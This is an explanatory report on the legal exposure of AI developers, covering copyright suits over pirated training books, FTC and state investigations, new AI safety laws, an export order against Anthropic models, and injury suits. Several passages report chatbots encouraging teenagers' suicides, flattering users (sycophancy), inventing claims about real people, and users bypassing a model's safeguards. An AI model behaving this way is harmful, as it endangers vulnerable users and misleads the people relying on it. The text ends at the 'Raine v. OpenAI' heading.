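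Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent, such as quoting a book in a review. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use that serves a new purpose is called transformative, which favours the defendant. Most AI cases depend on whether training is transformative and whether it harms the market for the originals.

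In most civil suits the plaintiff also has to prove a loss, which would be a problem for a novelist who lost only the price of one book. Copyright law offers statutory damages as an alternative. If the owner registered the work in time, the court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For this purpose, recklessness about the owner's rights counts as willful. If the defendant had no reason to suspect infringement, the court can award as little as $200 per work.

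Even so, $750 pays for very little of a lawyer's time. A class action solves this by letting a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It suits disputes over training data because a developer that downloads a whole library treats every book in it the same way. A company that copied half a million books can face half a million claims in one case.

### When copying becomes a crime

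The criminal provision is section 506 of Title 17 of the US Code. It applies to a person who willfully infringes a copyright in one of three situations, which OpenJurist's *17 USC 506* sets out:

- The infringement was for commercial advantage or private financial gain.
- Within 180 days, the person reproduced or distributed copies with a total retail value of more than $1,000.
- The person put a work that was still being prepared for release, such as an unfinished film, on a computer network open to the public, and knew or should have known that it was meant for commercial release.

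Congress added the second situation in 1997. Three years earlier, a federal judge had dismissed a fraud case against David LaMacchia, a student who had let people copy commercial software for free. LaMacchia had made no money from it, so criminal copyright law at the time did not cover him.

Section 2319 of Title 18 sets the penalties. A first offence with a commercial motive carries up to five years in prison if the defendant made or distributed at least 10 copies, worth more than $2,500 in total, within 180 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Copyright Infringement*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors. Without a commercial motive, the maximum at that scale is three years. Smaller cases are misdemeanours.

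A prosecutor must therefore prove that a valid copyright existed, that the defendant infringed it, that the infringement was willful, and that one of the three situations applied. A developer that downloads millions of books to build a commercial product easily passes the thresholds for value and number of copies. Willfulness is much harder to prove. Under the statute, evidence of copying alone does not establish it. In *United States v. Liu* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California, where most leading AI developers are based, held that the government must prove the defendant knew the copying was illegal. Recklessness does not meet this test, though it may cost a company $150,000 per work in a civil suit.

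Dennis Moran, a Nebraska police officer who also ran a video rental shop, used this defence successfully. He bought one genuine tape of each film, rented out a duplicate and kept the original safe from theft and damage. In 1991 a federal judge acquitted him because he sincerely, though wrongly, believed the law allowed him to "insure" his tapes this way. A belief does not have to be reasonable to defeat willfulness, although a jury is less likely to accept that someone really held an absurd one.

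An AI developer can make the same argument with far better support than Moran had. If its copying was fair use, there was no infringement and so no crime. If a court decides that it wasn't, the developer can still say that it honestly expected the opposite result and point to judges and law professors who agreed. To overcome that defence, a prosecutor would probably need evidence from inside the company, such as messages in which the people responsible admitted they were breaking the law.

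### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in federal court in San Francisco. The evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. About five million came from Library Genesis in June 2021, and about two million from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the pirated and the scanned books in a permanent digital library, from which its staff chose texts for training.

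On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But he did not extend fair use to the pirated library. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes this distinction in its headline. Anthropic had meant to keep the pirated books whether or not it trained a model on them, and each download replaced a purchase. Alsup added that buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies, which was due to begin in December 2025.

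In July 2025 he allowed the case to go ahead as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the final definition of the class. A book had to have an ISBN or an Amazon product number. Its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The timing matters because owners who register late cannot claim statutory damages. These conditions and the many duplicates reduced seven million copies to a list of 482,460 works. The court refused requests to add books to the list, including some from Italian publishers, but owners of books that are not on it can still sue Anthropic themselves.

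The possible damages follow from multiplying the amount per work by 482,460:

| | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum without willfulness | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the $72.4 billion maximum. A jury was unlikely to award the maximum, but Anthropic could not rule out a ruinous verdict. Investors had valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class action, and if it had succeeded, each owner would have had to sue separately. A judge might also have reduced a verdict of many billions of dollars because it was unconstitutionally large.

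The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, and Alsup gave preliminary approval a month later. After he left the bench, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 91% of the works, and only 350 had validly opted out on time. The authors' lawyers had lowered their fee request from $300 million to $187.5 million. The judge considered even that a windfall, because their hours at normal rates were worth about $27 million.

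Anthropic's legal weakness was in how it had acquired and kept pirated books. Alsup had ruled that training was fair use, and Anthropic states in the settlement that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the settlement as payment for using pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. The copyright owners gave up their claims over past copying and training, but they can still sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent for other developers.

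### Courts disagree about training

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He also ruled that the training was fair use, but for a narrower reason. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the training highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it. He suggested that other authors might succeed by showing that AI-written books would flood the market and reduce sales of books written by people. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competing authors.

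The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria held that Meta's downloads from pirate libraries had the same transformative purpose as the training they were for. He left open whether Meta had illegally distributed books by using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download files usually upload parts of them to others. Meta says the uploading was inherent to BitTorrent and therefore also fair use. But Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that a Meta engineer had written a script to prevent some of the uploading. In September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands its staff had typed on the servers. The authors suing Meta had asked in June for permission to appeal the ruling on training, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors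 Say*.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had not made fair use of Westlaw's headnotes in training its search engine. Westlaw is Thomson Reuters' legal database, and its headnotes are short summaries of points of law that editors write for each court opinion. A contractor turned thousands of them into practice questions, and ROSS used those to teach its system which passages answer a question well. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to take Westlaw's customers.

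The judgment covers 2,243 headnotes, and other issues remain for the trial court. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so a developer whose model writes new text can argue that its case is different. Lawyers still expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning against generative AI almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The reasoning could be most useful to publishers whose readers can get the same information from a chatbot.

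*The New York Times v. OpenAI* could test that argument, but it was still awaiting a ruling on fair use in November 2026. The Times and other news publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At $750 each, the minimum damages would be $8.1 billion. The minimum could be much lower, because the law treats a compilation as one work, and a whole issue of a newspaper may count as a compilation. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It considers the training probably fair, but not the way ChatGPT fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers.

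European courts, which have no American-style fair use rule, have also reached conflicting results. In London, Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI during the trial because it could not show that the company had trained its image generator in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, holding that the model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

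A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich decided against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was a form of copying. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. That judgment is not final either. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich judges compared a model that can reproduce a song to an MP3 file. They also applied American law to the training done in the United States and concluded that it was not fair use. Suno had obtained the songs by bypassing YouTube's download restrictions.

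### Could downloading from pirate libraries have been charged as a crime?

Anthropic's downloads fit much of section 506. The company copied millions of books for a commercial purpose, and Alsup found that co-founder Ben Mann, who downloaded them, knew they were pirated. Under the rule from the New York Central case, Mann's knowledge would count as Anthropic's. Alsup also wrote that the company could have bought the books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". A Meta engineer wrote in 2023 that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right", according to court filings.

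Prosecutors have charged people with supplying pirated works. In November 2022 the Justice Department announced criminal copyright charges against two Russians accused of running Z-Library, the site whose collection PiLiMi had copied. Prosecutors have also pursued mass downloading, though under other laws. In 2011 they charged the programmer Aaron Swartz with wire fraud and computer crimes for taking millions of articles from the academic database JSTOR through a university network. He died before trial. That case rested on how he gained access to the network and to JSTOR, whereas a company can download LibGen's files without breaking into anything because the site offers them to anyone.

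The main argument against a criminal charge is that someone can know a book is pirated without knowing that downloading it for training is a crime. Alsup and Chhabria, both experienced federal judges, disagreed within two days of each other about whether such downloads could be fair use, so it would be hard to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that an engineer knew the answer in 2021. But a prosecutor could still use a candid email from 2021 to show what Anthropic's staff believed at the time, whatever the judges later concluded. The evidence Alsup described is ambiguous, because Amodei's remark might mean that he wanted to evade the law or only that he found licensing slow and tedious.

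The Justice Department has also sided with developers on training. On 1 September 2026 it filed a statement in the OpenAI litigation arguing that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), it argued that compulsory "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". The judge is free to ignore the statement (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that the statement surprised the Copyright Office and leaves open whether a model's outputs infringe.

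The Department could still prosecute a company for building a pirated library without contradicting its view of training. But the defence would quote the statement to the jury if the judge allowed it, especially in a case about downloads made after September 2026. The statement would be less useful for older downloads, because nobody at Anthropic could have relied on it in 2021.

A prosecutor would also have to consider whether the civil settlement was enough. The maximum criminal fine for a company is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is larger. If the seven million copies were worth $20 each, the loss would be $140 million and the maximum fine $280 million, less than a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay the authors. But the settlement was under 1% of Anthropic's value in September 2025, so Steinzor's objection that carmakers treated civil penalties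 as minor could apply here.

Prosecutors have five years to bring copyright charges. That deadline passed in June 2026 for the LibGen downloads and falls in July 2027 for the PiLiMi downloads. Meta was still downloading from pirate libraries in 2024, so prosecutors have until 2029 to bring charges over those downloads.

As far as is publicly known, no US prosecutor has charged an AI developer with copyright infringement over training data or announced an investigation into it. Copyright prosecutions are rare in general. As of August 2026, TRAC, which compiles federal court data, listed only nine convictions under section 506 for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The lack of charges therefore does not necessarily mean that AI companies get special treatment.

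## Regulators and new AI laws rely on civil penalties, 2023 to 2026

Copyright owners have been able to sue for themselves. The FTC and state attorneys general mainly handle the cases where a danger has not hurt anyone yet or each person has lost little, such as the few dollars a subscriber usually loses when a chatbot works less well than advertised. They first used consumer-protection laws much older than AI. Since 2025 they have also had some laws written for AI, which punish developers almost entirely through civil penalties.

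### How the FTC brings a consumer-protection case

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive or harm customers. It may not have to prove that a claim was false either, because advertising a factual claim without reasonable evidence counts as deception.

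The FTC usually begins with a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in which it asked, among other things, about false statements ChatGPT had generated about real people. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. After investigating, the staff either close the investigation or recommend a complaint to the commissioners. Many companies settle at this point by agreeing to a consent order, which binds them without a trial.

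DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot subscription as "the world's first robot lawyer", settled in this way. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot did legal work as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check. The FTC's *DoNotPay Letters to Commenters* also say the company made false or misleading claims that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address, and that a subscription included features it lacked.

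DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. After receiving five public comments on the proposed order, the FTC approved the final version 5–0 in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 in consumer compensation and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It can keep selling the service, but it cannot advertise without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer.

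The $193,000 was not a fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The main threat to DoNotPay is a civil penalty for breaking the order, which can be up to $53,088 per violation at the rate set in January 2025. Each day of a continuing violation can count separately, and FTC orders usually last 20 years. Facebook agreed to an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken that order. The Justice Department filed the 2019 case, but it was also civil.

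The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled one against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commissioners concluded that the original complaint did not show a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

### Forty-two attorneys general and one subpoena

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and attorneys general often investigate a large company together. On 12 June 2026, a few days after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the company with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition. The coalition included 42 attorneys general, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

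The attorneys general want documents from OpenAI on its advertising, how it keeps users engaged, how it handles consumer and health data, and how it treats children and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* (2026) adds sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. A company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking while advertising it as safe for teenagers could face a deception claim over the advertising and an unfairness claim over the design. OpenAI told reporters it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

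Attorneys general have organised investigations this way for decades, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter. One office leads and serves a single subpoena, and all the members share the evidence. A small state can then join an investigation it could not afford alone, and the company only has to collect its documents once. Each attorney general can still decide separately whether to sue. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June without waiting for the coalition. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI another consumer-protection subpoena, over the hacking that resulted from its tests of AI agents (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

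Small state penalties can add up to large sums when a court imposes one for each violation. In California, a court can impose up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, and it has some freedom in deciding what counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted hundreds of thousands of violations, mostly brochures and other marketing material. If a court treated each of a million misled chatbot subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

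### What the new AI laws punish

A consumer-protection case usually depends on what a company told its customers. A developer that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue this way and would have no general duty to disclose its test results. California and New York have responded with laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, and the European Union has gone further. The narrower federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including those made with AI.

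| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Any criminal part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
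| TAKE IT DOWN Act, duties of platforms, since May 2026 | FTC | $53,088 per violation | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing images, since May 2025 | Federal prosecutors | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor, and a fine | Yes |

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those that also earn more than $500 million a year face its penalties. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), developers' main duties include publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent.

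Under SB 53's provisions in the California Business and Professions Code, a developer can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement the law prohibits, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The attorney general does not have to prove intent or harm, although a statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that followed its framework and reported everything on time would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model had killed a hundred people. The victims' families and any prosecutor would have to rely on ordinary law. Because developers write their own frameworks and can be penalised for breaking them, they have a reason to promise little.

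New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. It covers much the same developers and duties as SB 53, but developers must report safety incidents faster, within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

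The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act intentionally or negligently, giving it misleading information, or refusing it access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the limit for one violation of SB 53. The Commission imposes these administrative fines itself, and the company can challenge them in the EU's courts. The EU leaves criminal trials to its member states.

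The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake made with software. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or that the publication caused harm. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. If they don't, the FTC can treat the failure as a breach of one of its trade rules and seek civil penalties without a previous order. To get those penalties, it must show that the company knew, or should have realised, that it was breaking the rule.

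This division leaves out the company whose software made the image, unless it also published the image or runs a platform where users post. A company that only makes an image generator might do neither, but an AI company that also owns a social network could have to remove pictures its own model created.

### Why legislators chose civil penalties

California nearly included a criminal provision in its AI safety law. SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The California Legislature's summary of one draft described this as expanding the crime of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly giving false information, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been a crime, but critics warned that the bill could send developers to prison.

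In August 2024 Wiener replaced the certificates with ordinary statements of compliance. His office complained that opponents had misrepresented the provision, and argued that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents this as one of several changes made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. It notes that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability", though existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and adapt as the technology changed.

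SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, followed the advice of a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto, and it required disclosure instead of setting safety standards. The groups that sponsored it argued that it added little to what the companies were already doing voluntarily. That argument would have been hard to combine with a threat of prison. Criminal penalties would also have needed clear standards of conduct, which the legislators had deliberately avoided writing.

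In New York, legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul disagreed about the size of the penalties. The bill that passed in June 2025 allowed civil penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul insisted on rewriting it based on SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Industry lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know which rules applied to them, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the lower penalties brought New York closer to California.

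### Whether the penalties are large enough

The New York Law Journal (2025) called the final RAISE penalties "modest". The journalist David Dayen described Hochul's changes as "gutting" the bill and reported that critics expected them to make it harder for other states to regulate AI companies. These critics worry, as Steinzor does about carmakers, that a rich company may treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

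Simple arithmetic supports them. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even one with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that SB 53 can penalise, earns it in about 18 hours. A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose that delaying a launch to finish a safety test would cost $20 million, and the company sees a 50% chance of a penalty if it skips the test. Only a penalty above $40 million would deter it, and a penalty that large would require more than 40 violations under SB 53.

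Few companies calculate so coldly, and the money may not be their main concern. An attorney general's suit can expose internal documents and give private plaintiffs evidence for their own cases. Under the RAISE Act, a court can also order a company to change its conduct, which may cost much more than $3 million. But even a very large penalty does not always worry investors. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, and its shares rose on the day news of the settlement came out.

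Making the violations criminal would not solve this problem if prosecutors charged only the company, because a convicted company also pays a fine. Charging executives would make the difference, as Steinzor argued about carmakers.

Attorneys general also need staff to bring these cases. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on SB 53 and hire eight people, including lawyers, analysts and secretaries, a group that may well be smaller than a single developer's safety team.

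### How a civil investigation can end in a criminal charge

A company can violate a consumer-protection law without anyone there committing a crime. But its staff can commit a crime in how they respond to the investigation, even if the original conduct was lawful. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important carries up to five years in prison. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if it happens before any subpoena arrives. States have their own versions of these offences.

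In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a crime by hackers. The FTC was investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan testified to the agency in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. He did not tell the FTC. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. Uber avoided charges by admitting the cover-up and cooperating.

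Sullivan knew about the breach, and documents recorded what he did to hide it, so prosecutors did not need a new theory of how the law applies to technology. He had not stolen the data, and the FTC could not have prosecuted Uber for weak security. A manager at an AI company could be prosecuted in the same way for deleting test results after the June 2026 subpoena, or for telling investigators that a known failure had never occurred.

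Refusing to hand over documents is usually not a crime at first. A company can object that a demand is too broad, and the agency then has to ask a judge to enforce it. If the judge orders the company to comply and it still refuses, the judge can hold it in civil contempt and fine it daily until it complies. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defiance was willful. A breach of the FTC's own consent order normally leads only to civil penalties, because no judge issued the order.

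### The export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US government gave an AI developer an order directly enforceable by criminal penalties. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. The company had limited access to Mythos 5 because it was so good at finding security flaws. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

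Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It argued that this method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

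The Commerce Department often uses such "is informed" letters, usually to stop a company selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for that law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willfully violating an order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* gives the civil maximum as the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, so the civil penalty for a large sale can exceed the $1 million criminal fine. The Department can also take away a company's right to export.

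Defendants in export cases can often claim they did not know about the rule, but a letter addressed to the chief executive makes that defence much weaker. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running for foreign customers over the weekend, prosecutors could have cited the letter as evidence that its managers knew what the government had forbidden.

Anthropic might have replied, with respectable arguments, that the order was invalid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Customers use Claude this way. A bill pending in Congress would have given the Department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Members of the House asked whether the Department had followed the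 required process, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later testified that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

If a court agreed that the Department had no power to issue the order, a prosecution for disobeying it should fail. But believing the order was invalid might not protect anyone. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that a person who understands the law but considers it unconstitutional can still be convicted of willfully breaking it. Courts might apply the same reasoning to an export order. Executives who ignored the letter would have risked prison if their lawyers were wrong about how a judge would rule.

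Obeying the order and challenging it in court was much safer. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada did sue, arguing that the Department had exceeded its powers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he soon withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had complied within hours of receiving the letter, so prosecutors had no violation to charge.

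## Injured users and their families sue, 2024 to 2026

A family that blames a chatbot for a death has to rely on ordinary injury law, because it has no written order like the one in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic what it had to stop doing. The first prominent suit of this kind began in October 2024. By late 2026 there were dozens, most of them against OpenAI, over suicides, shootings, delusions and bad medical advice.

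### What a family must prove and what a prosecutor must add

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that these suits apply familiar legal doctrines to a new kind of harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), by the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues, makes claims typical of these suits, mainly product liability and negligence.

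Strict product liability concerns the product, so the family does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the family only has to show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the benefits were greater. Prosecutors cannot shift the burden this way, because the Constitution requires them to prove every element of a crime. A product can also be defective if it lacks a warning about a danger that the maker knew of or could have discovered.

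A negligence claim depends on how careful the company was. A wrongful death claim lets relatives recover for their own losses, but only if they prove a fault such as negligence or a defect. A survival claim lets the family pursue the case the dead person could have brought, including any punitive damages.

| California claim or crime | What the defendant did | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Sold a defective product that was a substantial factor in the death | None |
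| Failure to warn | Gave no adequate warning of a known or knowable danger | None |
| Negligence | Took less than reasonable care, which was a substantial factor in the death | Ordinary carelessness is enough |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Caused the death by conduct with a high risk of death or serious injury | Criminal negligence, far worse than ordinary carelessness |
| Assisting suicide | Aided, advised or encouraged the suicide | Deliberate |

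The main difference is therefore that a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind and a family need not. If the speaker has that state of mind, words alone can be enough for a manslaughter conviction. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because she had told her boyfriend by phone to resume a suicide attempt he had broken off, and had then not called for help. Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was doing. When a chatbot generates similar words, no employee may read them until after the death. The Raines' lawyers argue that any person who had written ChatGPT's messages to Adam would face prosecution. They may be right, but a company can be guilty only if its own people had the required state of mind.

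Families can also use criminal statutes without a prosecutor. Under negligence per se, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight suits against OpenAI. Four of the suits rely on California's law against assisting suicide, and one of those four also relies on its manslaughter law. The families need to prove only that the crime more likely than not occurred, and a win would not result in a criminal conviction.

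But they must still prove the state of mind the statute requires, which is harder than proving ordinary negligence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a similar claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Osbourne and his record company had not intended the young man's death.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

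Sewell Setzer III, a Florida schoolboy, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that they had designed the characters to pass for real people, even lovers, and had released the app to teenagers despite known dangers. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

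The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of their arguments. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she ruled the app is a product for claims about flaws in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it conveys. She let Garcia continue suing Google for its alleged part in developing the technology. Futurism reports that she dismissed the emotional-distress claim, which is hard to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

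Conway had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. The case was still in settlement talks in April, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

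### *Raine v. OpenAI*

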